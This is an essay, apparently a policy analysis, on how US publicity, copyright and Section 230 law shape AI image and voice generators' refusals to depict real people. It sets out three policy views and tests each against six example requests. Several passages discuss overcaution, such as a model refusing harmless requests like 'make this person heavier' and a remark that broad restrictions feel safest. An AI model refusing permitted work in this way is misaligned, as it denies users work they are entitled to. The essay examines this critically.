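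Federal copyright law may also block a claim that a state statute allows, and courts disagree about when. Tushnet (2026), in *Court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented*, discussed a ruling against a woman who had posed for swimwear photographs and objected to how a company later used them. The court held that because she had helped make a copyrighted advertisement, she could not use publicity law to stop it. An appeals court in Chicago had let a similar claim proceed in 2005. This doubt can favour developers, but they still have to pay lawyers to argue the point.

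### Whose use is it?

Most of these statutes assume that the person who uses a likeness also made or chose it. With a generator, the marketer requests and publishes the shoe advert, but the developer's model draws the actor's face. If only the marketer "uses" the likeness, the developer's p is close to zero.

Some plaintiffs sue only the AI company's customer. *How Suit Over an AI George Carlin May Lead to Legislation* (Chauvet and Jarquin, 2024) explains that the comedian's estate sued a podcast's company and performers after the podcast released an hour of AI-made comedy in his voice. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* reports that a woman who had agreed to be a brand ambassador sued the brand for posting an AI-made video of her partially nude.

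The New York ruling went further. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* summarises the case, which two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, brought against Lovo, which sells synthetic voices. The actors had recorded samples for people who said they were for research and who turned out to be Lovo employees. Lovo then sold clones of the voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Its customers used the clones in podcasts and advertisements, but the court found that Lovo may itself have used the voices commercially, by making its software more attractive to subscribers.

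That reasoning might extend to an image generator that attracts subscribers by drawing celebrities. The case against Lovo is easier to make, however, because it offered two particular people's voices as products, whereas a general image model can draw an actor its developer never thought about. The court also ruled at an early stage, when it had to assume the actors' allegations were true.

Of the three states, only Tennessee has a statute that addresses toolmakers directly. The statute makes a company liable for distributing software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, if the company knows the person has not authorised it. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *The ELVIS Act*, calls this a new form of liability for people who did not make the unauthorised use themselves.

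An app that only imitates Drake would plainly qualify. A general image generator probably would not, since it exists to draw almost anything. A voice-cloning service falls in between, because each clone copies one identifiable person but the service clones many people. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that courts have not yet interpreted the phrase.

In both California and Tennessee, liability requires knowledge. A developer whose output filter recognises a broadcaster's voice may have the knowledge that makes it liable if it releases the clip. A company might therefore decide it is safer to have no such filter, or to block every match.

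In a California case over fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook, Meta claimed ignorance because software, not a person, had reviewed them. The judge called this argument "confounding", since Meta had chosen to rely on the software. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticised the ruling for not properly examining when a machine can be said to know something.

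### The split over Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, a defence that most publishers lack. The section does not affect "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes state publicity law.

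In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. CCBill LLC* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued a web host and a payment company that served sites carrying stolen copies. Many of the models had transferred their publicity rights to the publisher. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that Section 230's exception for "intellectual property" applies only to federal intellectual property, so Section 230 barred the state publicity claim. The court reasoned that because state laws vary so much, a broader reading would mean "no litigant will know if he is entitled to immunity" until a court decides.

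The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), ruling for Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster. A photograph taken without her knowledge had appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating app. Two of the three judges held that the exception covers state laws as well as federal ones and that Pennsylvania's publicity statute is an intellectual property law. The third judge agreed with the Ninth Circuit. Goldman noted in *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* that courts outside the Ninth Circuit had almost uniformly rejected its reading.

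Hepp's victory was narrow. Pennsylvania's statute protects only people who have invested time, effort and money in the commercial value of their identity, so it would not help the classmate. The court expressed no view on other states' laws, and it dismissed Reddit and Imgur from the case because their dealings with Pennsylvania had too little to do with the photograph. Rothman (2021) pointed out in *Third Circuit Holds that Newscaster's Right of Publicity Claim can Proceed* that Facebook could still have escaped liability if it had only distributed the advertisement without reason to know of the problem.

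For a generator, the disagreement may matter less than whether the output came from "someone else". Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, does not think it protects a company whose own chatbot supplies the content, according to Reason. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, though no court had settled the point.

Two rulings by the same judge on 24 March 2026 show where Section 230's protection might end. Both concerned Facebook advertisements for worthless Chinese shares. In *Suddeth*, scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses to fake their endorsement, and the plaintiffs blamed Meta for promoting the advertisements. The judge held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had chosen the content. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written and illustrated some of the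 advertisements, and the judge refused to apply Section 230.

In an earlier case, the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over advertisements that used his name and face, including deepfake videos, to promote fraudulent investments. According to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms*, the court found a factual dispute over whether Meta had helped create the advertisements and declined to dismiss his likeness claim.

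The March ruling in *Bouck* gives developers only limited guidance. In June the judge dismissed the case on other grounds, because federal securities law barred the claims once the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped to make the false statements. The law firm Katten warned in *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that the March ruling might still encourage more lawsuits, although it binds no other court. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit ruled that companies that lose an early argument over Section 230 can't appeal until the case ends, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). A developer may therefore have to pay for a full trial before an appeals court can rule that it was immune.

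### Law or reputation?

Even if nobody sues, a picture can cost a developer money by bringing bad press or spoiling a deal with a film studio. If q is the chance of such an episode and R is its cost, the developer gains by refusing when p × L + q × R exceeds b. Suppose one picture in 100 million causes a scandal costing $20 million. That adds 20 cents to the expected cost of each request, so a developer that gains 5 cents by fulfilling a request would do better to refuse it, even if the law were clear.

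Several refusals fit this explanation better than the legal one. OpenAI refused to imitate living artists, although copyright does not protect style. Its 2023 ban on public figures covered satire, which Tennessee law explicitly exempts, and its current policies forbid campaign material, which California's publicity statute exempts. Its block on depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora also covered educational films, although Chauvet and Jarquin note that state publicity laws typically leave room for expressive works. Midjourney blocked depictions of Biden and Trump, even though the law gives people unusual freedom to depict them. California later passed a law on election deepfakes that applied to online platforms, but a federal judge struck it down, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported.

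Some refusals may come from neither calculation. Joanne Jang gave examples in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, her reservoirsamples post about OpenAI's opt-out list. The model had refused requests such as "make this person heavier" because it lacked clear guidelines, and Jang worried that this implied there was something offensive about being heavy. She also admitted that "broad restrictions always feel safest (and easiest!)". She does not mention lawsuits, but an employee would have good reason not to discuss her company's legal exposure in public.

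Developers have also permitted things when the law was doubtful or getting stricter. OpenAI began to allow pictures of public figures in March 2025, less than nine months after Tennessee's act took effect. It offered an opt-out, although California requires prior consent for commercial use and does not treat silence as consent. The cost model fits this decision if OpenAI expected the new image generator to be very popular, which would raise b. But outsiders can't observe b, so they could make the model fit almost any decision after the fact.

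The use of Grok to undress real people in images is a stronger counterexample. Sexual deepfakes were already a crime in some states, yet X announced technical limits only after a public scandal. xAI has since challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification". According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*, a judge declined on 4 September 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues and left the constitutional questions for later.

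The timing of other changes also suggests that companies were protecting their reputations. ElevenLabs introduced its list of blocked voices after the fake Biden call, and Meta removed its celebrity bots when Reuters was about to publish. OpenAI tightened Sora after complaints from King's estate and from Bryan Cranston, whose union and agents represent people the company might want to work with. None of these companies was responding to a court judgment on the practice it changed. But an estate or a union can also sue, so a complaint from one raises both p and q. Publicity seems to explain when companies change their rules and which people they name. Legal risk more plausibly explains standing precautions that attract little attention, such as requiring consent for uploaded photographs.

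Artists' names may carry a different legal risk, that of copyright suits over training data. If typing an illustrator's name produces a convincing picture, that picture could help her argue that the model learned from her work. A developer would then have a reason to block her name even though her style is free to imitate. But blocking names does not necessarily prevent a lawsuit. Suno rejected prompts that named musicians, and the singer Jason Isbell and several others still brought a proposed class action accusing it of exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

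## The view that imitation should need consent

Actors' unions, record labels, many visual artists and the estates of dead performers hold that a convincing imitation of a person should need that person's agreement. On this view, a generative model should refuse to imitate anyone who has not opted in, so that people don't have to discover fakes of themselves and object to them.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has campaigned hardest for this rule. Its open letter for the NO FAKES Act, the proposed federal law on replicas, drew more than 16,000 signatures, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) makes the fullest policy case. The Office received about 1,000 comments on replicas and style, over 90% of them from individuals, and most commenters wanted a new federal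 law. People who feel threatened are more likely to write in, so the comments are a poor measure of public opinion.

Supporters make four separate arguments, which justify different refusals.

### Identity belongs to the person

María Elvira Salazar, who introduced the House version of the NO FAKES Act, said "Your identity belongs to you" in Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). SAG-AFTRA's *Support the NO FAKES Act*, a letter-writing page for the public, has the slogan "Not my face. Not my voice." After Sora 2 users made videos of him, Bryan Cranston defended performers' "personal and professional right to manage replication of our voice and likeness", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

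If imitation is wrong because it takes a decision away from the person imitated, the wrong does not depend on fame or lost income, and even a flattering fake can be wrong. The Copyright Office accepted much of this. It recommended protecting everyone, whether or not their identity has commercial value, and covering non-commercial uses because the harm is often personal.

The argument becomes harder to apply when people can sell the rights to their identity. Universal Music told the Office that people should be able to transfer a replica right in whole or in part, like other intellectual property. But a singer who sold the right to her voice outright at 20 would need the buyer's consent to replicate it herself. The singer FKA twigs asked Congress to rule out perpetual licences. The Office proposed banning outright transfers and suggested limiting most licences to five or ten years. Once a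 licence expired, a label could keep selling the recordings it had already made but could not use the replica to make new ones.

Supporters also disagree about how to treat replicas of dead people. Jodi Long of SAG-AFTRA told California lawmakers that people should not have to fear becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet" after they die. The bill she was supporting, which the legislature later passed, required an estate's consent for replicas of dead performers. The talent agency WME told the Copyright Office that unauthorised deepfakes threaten estates' interest in "preserving and strengthening artists' legacies".

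The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, replied that American law has never recognised defamation of the dead. The Copyright Office concluded that a right lasting beyond death was not needed to protect working artists, the public or the dignity of the living. If Congress wanted one, the Office recommended an initial term of less than twenty years, perhaps with an extension while someone was still using the persona commercially.

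### A replica competes for paid work

SAG-AFTRA wants to protect performers from "having to compete against their own digital replica". A producer with scans of a few extras can fill a crowd scene without hiring anyone, and the Copyright Office found that some film projects had already replaced background actors with digital extras. The union's chief executive called the Senate hearing on the bill "of existential importance to the livelihood of our members" in *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024).

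Bennett (2026), the union's general counsel, argues in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* that free speech does not include a right to copy someone's voice or face "to create a market substitute for their labor". He relies on *Zacchini*, a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that broadcast a human cannonball's entire act without his consent. The comparison works for the lost income, since people who have seen the act on television have less reason to buy a ticket. However, the station showed a real performance, whereas a replica usually shows an actor doing something they never did.

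Performers have won some of this protection by contract. The film and television agreement that followed the 2023 strike set rules on consent and pay for replicas. According to SAG-AFTRA, a 2024 agreement with record companies requires a label to get the artist's consent, pay a minimum amount and give details of the intended use before it releases a recording with a replica of the artist's voice. These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so they would not stop a stranger from making another song like "Heart on My Sleeve".

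A consent rule for likeness would solve only part of the employment problem. A synthetic actor that resembles no one in particular could take as much work from actors as a replica could, yet no individual could refuse consent to its likeness. In September 2025 SAG-AFTRA condemned "Tilly Norwood", an AI-generated actor whose makers were reportedly seeking an agent for it. The union objected that the character came from a program trained on "the work of countless professional performers" without permission or pay (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

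### Harm arrives before the remedy

Sean Astin, the union's president, told Congress that deepfakes do damage quickly because viewers have no duty to check them. "They just keep scrolling," he said (Weisberger, 2026, *Sean Astin tells Congress AI should not get to steal your face*). People on X viewed one sexual deepfake of Taylor Swift 47 million times before the platform suspended the account that posted it.

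Some losses are very hard to reverse. The Copyright Office cites fraudsters who stole $25.6 million from a multinational firm by imitating its staff on a video call. It also describes a deepfake of a union leader urging members to reject a contract he had negotiated. A court order issued after the ballot closed would have done little to help him.

A victim may not be able to find the person who posted a fake, and platforms do not always help. Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music, told the Senate that some platforms had resisted his company's removal requests, and that some had argued that Section 230 exempted them from complying.

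The speed at which imitations spread does not by itself show that all of them need consent, because a harmless clip can spread as fast as a harmful one. The argument from speed is strongest for sexual images, fraud and fake political statements, which can do most of their damage within a few hours. To require consent for an affectionate birthday video of a film star, supporters have to return to the argument that her face belongs to her.

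### Prevention at the source

A victim may have to get a clip removed from every site where it appears, but the developer can stop its model from producing the clip at all. Performers therefore took their complaints about Sora 2 to OpenAI. TheWrap quoted Astin welcoming an opt-in system in which "all artists have the ability to choose whether they wish to participate".

Under an opt-in system, the developer would also know whether the actor in the shoe advert had agreed, which its filters could not work out. A developer that records who has agreed, and to what uses, can refuse by default to imitate anyone else without having to interpret endorsement contracts.

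The Copyright Office did not go this far. It recommended liability for distributing an unauthorised replica but not for merely making one, because people might make replicas privately as artistic experiments or for entertainment. It considered online services "best positioned to prevent the continuing harm" in many circumstances, but it was discussing services that host or link to replicas, so its reasoning supports removing replicas quickly more directly than having models refuse to make them.

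OpenAI asked the Office for legal protection for technology providers that do not induce users to make non-consensual replicas and that take steps to limit harmful uses. Such a rule would reward refusals without requiring consent for every private picture.

Each developer controls only its own products. A determined user can switch to another service or run a downloadable model without the filters, so it is too strong to say that only developers can prevent imitation at scale. Refusals probably deter casual users more, since someone who might make a cruel clip in a popular app would not install special software to do it.

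### Likeness without style

Visual artists and writers make a similar case about style. The illustrator Karla Ortiz told Congress that a model trained on artists' work can instantly produce "facsimiles of their hard work". The Authors Guild said AI appropriates "a part of their personality". An anonymous artist told the Copyright Office that in November 2023 the top Google result for the painter Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of her work. The comment said such artists were competing with "a distorted version of themselves".

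The Copyright Office took these complaints seriously but left style out of the federal right it proposed. It gave several reasons:

- Protecting style would conflict with copyright's exclusion of ideas, especially when a style appears only across several works.
- It is usually hard to separate an artist's style from a particular work and define it.
- Later artists need to be able to borrow and develop a style, as Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, both argued.
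- Other laws may already cover the worst cases, such as selling an imitation as the artist's own work, and an output that copies protected parts of a particular picture can still infringe copyright.

The Office said it might reconsider if existing laws proved inadequate. Adobe had proposed a narrower right for artists, covering only intentional imitation with AI for commercial gain.

A person can therefore support consent for likeness without supporting it for style. A realistic replica gives a false impression of one identifiable person, who can be asked for permission. An illustrator may share her style with her teachers and everyone who learned from her, so it is unclear who else would have to agree. But the arguments about competition and speed apply to style, which is why artists find the distinction unfair. A narrower rule against presenting imitations under McKernan's name could partly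 address her complaint.

### Exceptions and the six requests

Most supporters accept that some depictions should not need consent. Bennett lists news, commentary, satire, parody and "limited documentary or historical uses" among the bill's exemptions, and admits they are "a hard swallow" for performers. His union's 2023 contract with the studios also exempts replicas in satire, docudramas and biographical works when the First Amendment protects the use. In a statement reported by TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, the union said control over replicas "cannot harm the freedom of expression our industry relies upon".

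Supporters disagree about how to write these exceptions. The studios wanted fixed categories so that filmmakers could know the rules before spending money. The record labels' association, the RIAA, warned that fixed categories might exempt too much, and preferred to let courts weigh each case. The Copyright Office sided with the RIAA, noting that an exception for all expressive works could cover "Heart on My Sleeve". It suggested that courts consider the purpose of a replica, the harm it caused, whether it was labelled and whether it was meant to deceive. The RIAA still supports the NO FAKES Act, although the bill lists exempt categories (RIAA, 2026).

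A court can weigh those factors after hearing from both sides, but a prompt filter has to classify a request in a fraction of a second, using only the user's description. A developer would probably need fixed categories even if the law used a balancing test.

A developer that adopted the consent view would refuse the shoe advert until the actor agreed to it. Bennett says a valid licence must specifically describe the intended use, so an actor's consent to an animated film would not cover the advert. The developer would also refuse to undress the classmate, whatever the uploader claimed about her consent. All four arguments except the one about paid work apply to her case, and none of the usual exceptions do. The Copyright Office favoured criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes.

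The caricature of the sleeping senator would be allowed as satire. The publisher could keep its warm narrator, at least at first, because it had not tried to copy anyone. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Office that a lookalike produced "by pure mathematical chance" should not create liability. If the broadcaster complained, the question would be whether the voice was a replica of hers or only similar to it.

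Supporters would disagree about the other two requests. The Copyright Office's approach would allow the café poster, but many illustrators would want the model to ask for consent, especially if the prompt named one of them. Estates would want to approve the classroom film, but the Office would not require any right after death. The studios' proposed exception would cover a historical film unless it was meant to pass as an authentic recording and did so. Everyone except the estates should therefore accept a clearly labelled reconstruction.

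### A veto for the powerful

Critics fear that people with lawyers and agents would use a consent rule to block depictions they dislike. *Tell Congress* (2026), a post on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Deeplinks blog, argues that the NO FAKES Act would create a broad property right in a person's "look, voice, and general style" and restrict speech that the First Amendment protects. The foundation earlier told the Copyright Office that platforms facing expensive lawsuits were "likely to cave to censorious demands". A realistic satirical video of a senator is the hard case, because it looks like a replica and she has good reason to refuse consent.

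Bennett replies that the bill covers only highly realistic clones of identifiable people and does not restrict other ways of referring to or depicting them. The Council for Innovation Promotion's *Fact Check* (2026) calls the fear of over-censorship "speculation" that overlooks harm already happening to real people. It cites the exemptions and the damages of $5,000 or more against anyone who knowingly files a false takedown notice, and says people whose work is wrongly flagged would have clear legal recourse.

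These safeguards are better suited to takedowns than to refusals. The penalty would not apply to a senator's staff who sincerely believed that a video fell outside the satire exemption, but the satirist could at least contest the staff's takedown notice and defend the video in court. If the model had refused to make the video, there would be no notice to contest, and no court would decide whether the exemption applied.

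## The view that resemblance should be allowed and misuse punished

Civil-liberties groups and several scholars of publicity rights hold that people may generally depict one another without permission, and that the law should intervene when someone uses a depiction to cheat, defame or abuse. A developer that took this view would refuse very few requests and leave users responsible for what they did with the results.

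### New rights and refusals

Most of these critics oppose a bill rather than a company's filters. In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and nine other groups urged the Senate Judiciary Committee not to advance the NO FAKES Act in its current form. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). In an earlier coalition letter, CDT (2025) asked Congress to examine existing law first and legislate narrowly where it found gaps.

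This position concerns what the government may compel, so a developer can choose to refuse caricatures without contradicting it. The groups object to refusals mainly when liability causes them. The libertarian Cato Institute predicts that if the bill passes, cautious companies will "layer on restrictions and extra authorization steps".

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, objected to the refusals themselves. OpenAI also supported the NO FAKES bill when senators introduced it, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). These positions are compatible, because a company can let its users draw actors and still want a law against distributing unauthorised replicas. The bill would make toolmakers liable for tools "primarily designed" to make such replicas, a category that probably excludes general image generators.

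The publicity-rights scholar Jennifer Rothman opposes the bill partly because it would permit too much. She told Popp in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* that its ten-year licences would let a company make replicas the person depicted never specifically approved. She would accept a federal law that required real consent to each use and stopped replicas from deceiving the public.

### Imitation as ordinary speech

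Films, novels and cartoons often depict real people without permission. Sheffner (2024), a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, told the Senate that states passing publicity statutes in recent decades had routinely exempted expressive works. He argued that without such exemptions, publicity rights could discourage art, humour, journalism and political commentary.

Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor, thinks courts have protected words much better than pictures. In *A Mask that Eats into the Face*, Tushnet (2015) argues that everyone agrees a biographer needs no consent from a celebrity, so the same should hold "when a comic artist picks up a pencil or a programmer opens a file". She would confine the right of publicity to advertising. She also points out that someone bringing a publicity claim, unlike a public figure suing for defamation, does not have to prove that a statement was false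 or that the publisher lied or was reckless about the truth.

Mark Lemley, another law professor, accepts in *Privacy, Property, and Publicity* (2019) that some people arguably suffer harm to their dignity from how they are depicted. His examples are Olivia de Havilland, who sued over her portrayal in a television drama, and a soldier who disliked the character based on him in *The Hurt Locker*. Both eventually lost in court. Lemley writes that "often we want those harms to occur", because the public needs journalists, documentary makers and even "the makers of trashy biopics". He also rejects lost licence fees as a justification for the right, because people could charge those fees only if the law already gave them control over their likeness.

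If each person could veto uses of their persona, a memoir might need the consent of everyone in it. At a conference in February 2026, Tushnet noted that she could not tell her own life story without telling some of her husband's (*WIPIP Panel 3*, 2026).

This argument is harder to defend for realistic replicas than for comics. Kugler (2024) argues that the exemptions for expressive works, which make biopics possible, are too broad for deepfakes. A deepfake can pass for the performer as no stunt double in make-up could, so it may deceive the audience or take work from the performer.

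Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, separates cases by whether the person authorised the depiction and whether it deceives the public into taking it for an authentic recording. She would tolerate some unauthorised deepfakes, such as political commentary that fools nobody, but thinks the First Amendment protects deceptive ones least. By that test, the free-expression argument applies fully to a drawn caricature, but to a photorealistic video only while viewers can tell it isn't real. A developer can label the video but can't stop someone from cropping the label out.

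Politicians may not draw the line where Rothman does. During the committee's debate on the NO FAKES Act, Senator Peter Welch said the law was needed to stop an AI-made advertisement attacking a congresswoman from his state, because the advertisement "was not satire". The Cato Institute cites this as a sign of how the people depicted would read the bill's exceptions.

### What a toolmaker can know

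EFF compares generators to Photoshop. It argues that an AI company shouldn't be liable for merely providing a tool for other people's expression, just as nobody holds Adobe liable when someone uses Photoshop to suggest that a president can't read. Rothman told Popp that OpenAI makes a similar defence when people sue it for defamation: "We're not the bad actor here."

A filter cannot detect whether the shoe advert will stay in a private slide deck or go on a billboard, and a name in the prompt is weak evidence of what the user intends. Tushnet's conference notes describe a talk by Rebecca Curtin about the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*. Its heroine looks like the actress Zendaya because the comic's maker used her name in the prompts, but she is a new character in a new story. A filter that blocked the name would have stopped the comic whether or not the comic violated anyone's rights.

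The comparison with Photoshop has limits. Photoshop's traditional tools required the user to supply the face and do the work, whereas a generator can supply an actor's face from a description of what the user wants. Sometimes that description reveals the misuse before the model generates anything, as with a request to undress a classmate, and the developer then cannot claim ignorance.

### Jang's case against blanket refusals

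Jang explained OpenAI's March 2025 change of policy in a post on her blog, reservoirsamples. She wrote that employees of AI labs should not be "the arbiters of what people should and shouldn't be allowed to create". Part of her reason, she said, was that after each launch the company discovered uses its staff had never imagined, along with some that seemed obvious in hindsight.

She also thought that staff weighed harms and benefits unfairly when they asked whether anyone really needed better memes, given that the same memes could hurt people. That question weighs small, everyday benefits against a hypothetical worst case, which nearly always seems more important. Refusals also prevent benefits that nobody records, because a joke or a lesson that a model declined to make leaves no trace. Jang quoted a colleague, Jason Kwon, who said that "the safest model is the one that refuses everything",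 but that this is not what models are for.

Her argument adds the user's benefit, which the developer's cost calculation leaves out. But it does not establish how large that benefit is, and a company that sells image generation gains from assuming it is large. Jang still wanted the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI kept stronger protections for minors and was trying to separate educational uses of hate symbols from harmful ones. She described the change as a move from blanket refusals towards a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

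Critics of private refusals also object that a court has to hear the speaker and give reasons before it suppresses a picture, while a filter does neither. In *Feature Request*, on OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 asked the company to treat traditional fine art depicting public figures differently from photorealistic images. Someone signing as "Mark G." replied that the suggestion was thoughtful and that he had passed it to the team as a feature request, but he didn't promise any change. OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions, but it both makes the rules and decides the appeals.

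A refusal is milder than a court order, though, because the artist on the forum could still paint the picture by hand or try another generator. Courts also offer little protection to people without money. EFF's *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed* criticizes the bill's exceptions for parody and satire as "cold comfort for those who cannot afford to litigate". A fast, independent appeal against refusals might help such users more than a right to sue, but these critics have focused on the legislation.

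### Laws already on the books

If existing law already punished every serious misuse, refusals would add little. In *Statement of Jennifer E. Rothman*, Rothman (2024) told a House subcommittee that Tom Hanks had a "clear winner" under state publicity law over the fake dental advertisement. She thought Taylor Swift had a straightforward claim over a fake promotion for Le Creuset cookware, as did Drake and The Weeknd over "Heart on My Sleeve". This kind of misuse predates AI. In 1907, Thomas Edison won a case against a company that used his name and likeness to sell a supposed medicine. Rothman concluded that the bar for new law should be high, though she did not think existing law dealt with every threat.

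This argument is hard to reconcile with proposals to narrow publicity rights. Rothman's confidence about the Drake song depends on a right that covers performances as well as advertisements, and that applies even when there is a disclaimer. Under Tushnet's proposal, the right would cover a song only if someone used it as an advertisement. Lemley would model the right on trademark law, as a protection against deception, so a song clearly labelled as an imitation would probably be lawful.

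Lemley and Rothman agree on most outcomes but disagree about the basis for the right. Rothman bases it on personal liberty and dignity, partly so that nobody can sell it outright. Lemley replies that claims of injured dignity are the most dangerous to free speech, because the plaintiff usually wants to change what someone else is saying. Lemley's approach would justify a developer in refusing fake endorsements and forgeries, while Rothman's could also justify refusing some openly fake videos that degrade the person shown.

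Sexual images exposed a gap in the laws against misuse. Ramsey (2024), a law professor, told the Senate that false-endorsement law might not apply to explicit deepfakes, since it covers only uses connected with goods or services. She recommended separate legal claims for separate harms, with specific exceptions for protected speech. Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice. Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace* describes the law as largely untested and notes that free-speech advocates worry about its vague wording.

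The act supports the case for narrow laws, since only two members of Congress voted against it while the broader NO FAKES Act is still pending. But it shows that those who called existing law sufficient in early 2024 were too optimistic about one of the worst harms.

### When punishment comes late

Punishing misuse works only if someone can find the culprit, and victims often can't. De Lima (2026), in *Can the Right of Publicity Survive AI?*, argues that detecting a violation, tracing it and getting a remedy costs more than almost any individual claim is worth. Rothman concedes much of this. Popp told her about Philadelphia-area students who had secretly uploaded pictures of their teachers to Sora 2 to make mocking videos. Rothman listed several claims the teachers might have, then asked whether they would really hire a lawyer and sue their students. Even if a teacher got one copy removed,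 others would appear elsewhere.

One reply is that public enforcement can spare victims the cost of suing. In *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, David Louk (2026), a deputy city attorney in San Francisco writing in a personal capacity, recommends prioritizing action by governments and platforms over individual lawsuits. He writes about intimate deepfakes and cites an estimate that 24 million people a month were visiting "nudification" websites by September 2023. A government can sue a website that serves thousands of abusers without identifying each one, and a rule requiring removal within 48 hours works even when nobody knows who posted the picture.

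Free-speech groups also defend anonymity, which makes enforcement harder. Under the NO FAKES Act, a person who believed that an anonymous user had posted an unauthorised replica could get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify them, without a judge weighing the evidence. The Cato Institute warns that this would expose whistleblowers and critics of governments. Requiring a judge's approval would protect them better but give culprits more time. The groups' reply to the objection is therefore strongest where money can repair the harm and the culprit has a business to protect, and weakest for intimate images and for a forgery released the night before an election.

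### How the six requests would come out

The model would draw the actor lacing up the shoe. If the marketer published the picture without his consent, the actor could easily find and sue the shoe company. The model would also draw the sleeping senator for the cartoonist. Lemley and Rothman would both want the law to cover the forged photograph of the senator taking a bribe, but a strict defender of tools would still let the model make it, since a film-maker might need the same image as a prop.

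Under this view, the publisher would keep the warm narrator. FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression* objects to laws that could cover developers whose models "sometimes output a voice or face that resembles a real person". The café owner would also get the poster, since none of these critics wants a property right in style.

FIRE's leading example is close to the history teacher's film. In it, a fourth-grade teacher generates a video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. FIRE fears that the bill's exception for historical works would not cover the video if it looked too authentic. Under Rothman's test, a clear label would remove most of the danger that pupils would mistake it for archive footage.

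The view is least settled on the case of a user who uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks the model to undress her. Under Jang's version, the model would refuse, because the harm is plain and OpenAI gives minors stronger protection. Someone who thought toolmakers should never judge a request would have to rely on the Take It Down Act, which punishes publication. A user who made the picture and kept it to himself would not break that law, so only the model's refusal would prevent it.

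## The view that opt-out lists and licences should decide

Some performers, agents and AI companies would let the person depicted decide. One actor may enjoy appearing in strangers' films while another would hate it, so any single rule made by a developer or legislature would be wrong for one of them. Each person would instead record a choice in a register or sign a contract, and models would follow it.

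The actor Cate Blanchett co-founded a nonprofit that runs such a register. Stanciuc (2026), in *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*, quotes her saying that "every person deserves the right to decide how AI can or cannot use" their identity. Joanne Jang gave a similar reason for OpenAI's opt-out list.

Supporters disagree about whether the system should be opt-out or opt-in. If one person in a thousand registers a preference, the default applies to the other 999.

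### Registers

In March 2025, OpenAI introduced an opt-out list that public figures could join by filling in a form. A few weeks later, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) remarked that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. The list may still exist, but OpenAI's September 2026 safety document for its image generator does not mention it.

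eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports that OpenAI has opposed opt-outs for training data, arguing that they create "significant implementation challenges". Blocking a name in a finished product is probably easier than finding and removing every picture of a person before training.

If each company kept its own list, an actor would have to find and fill in dozens of forms. Blanchett's nonprofit, RSL Media, tries to avoid this with one free register, the Human Consent Registry, which opened in June 2026 to people in the United States and the European Union. Users enter their name, profession and a website or social media account, then choose "prohibited", "permitted with terms" or "permitted", according to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*. They receive an ID that AI systems can check. *Putting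 the Brakes on Deepfakes* argues that rights need this kind of "machine-to-machine" enforcement to work against AI.

No law requires a developer to check the register. The law firm Venable suggests in *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) that the register's main legal value for now is as evidence of what a person had agreed to. If Congress passed the NO FAKES Act, a company's failure to check might also help to show that it knowingly disregarded someone's rights. Under current state laws that require knowledge for liability, however, a cautious company might prefer not to check the register.

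### Replicas and licences

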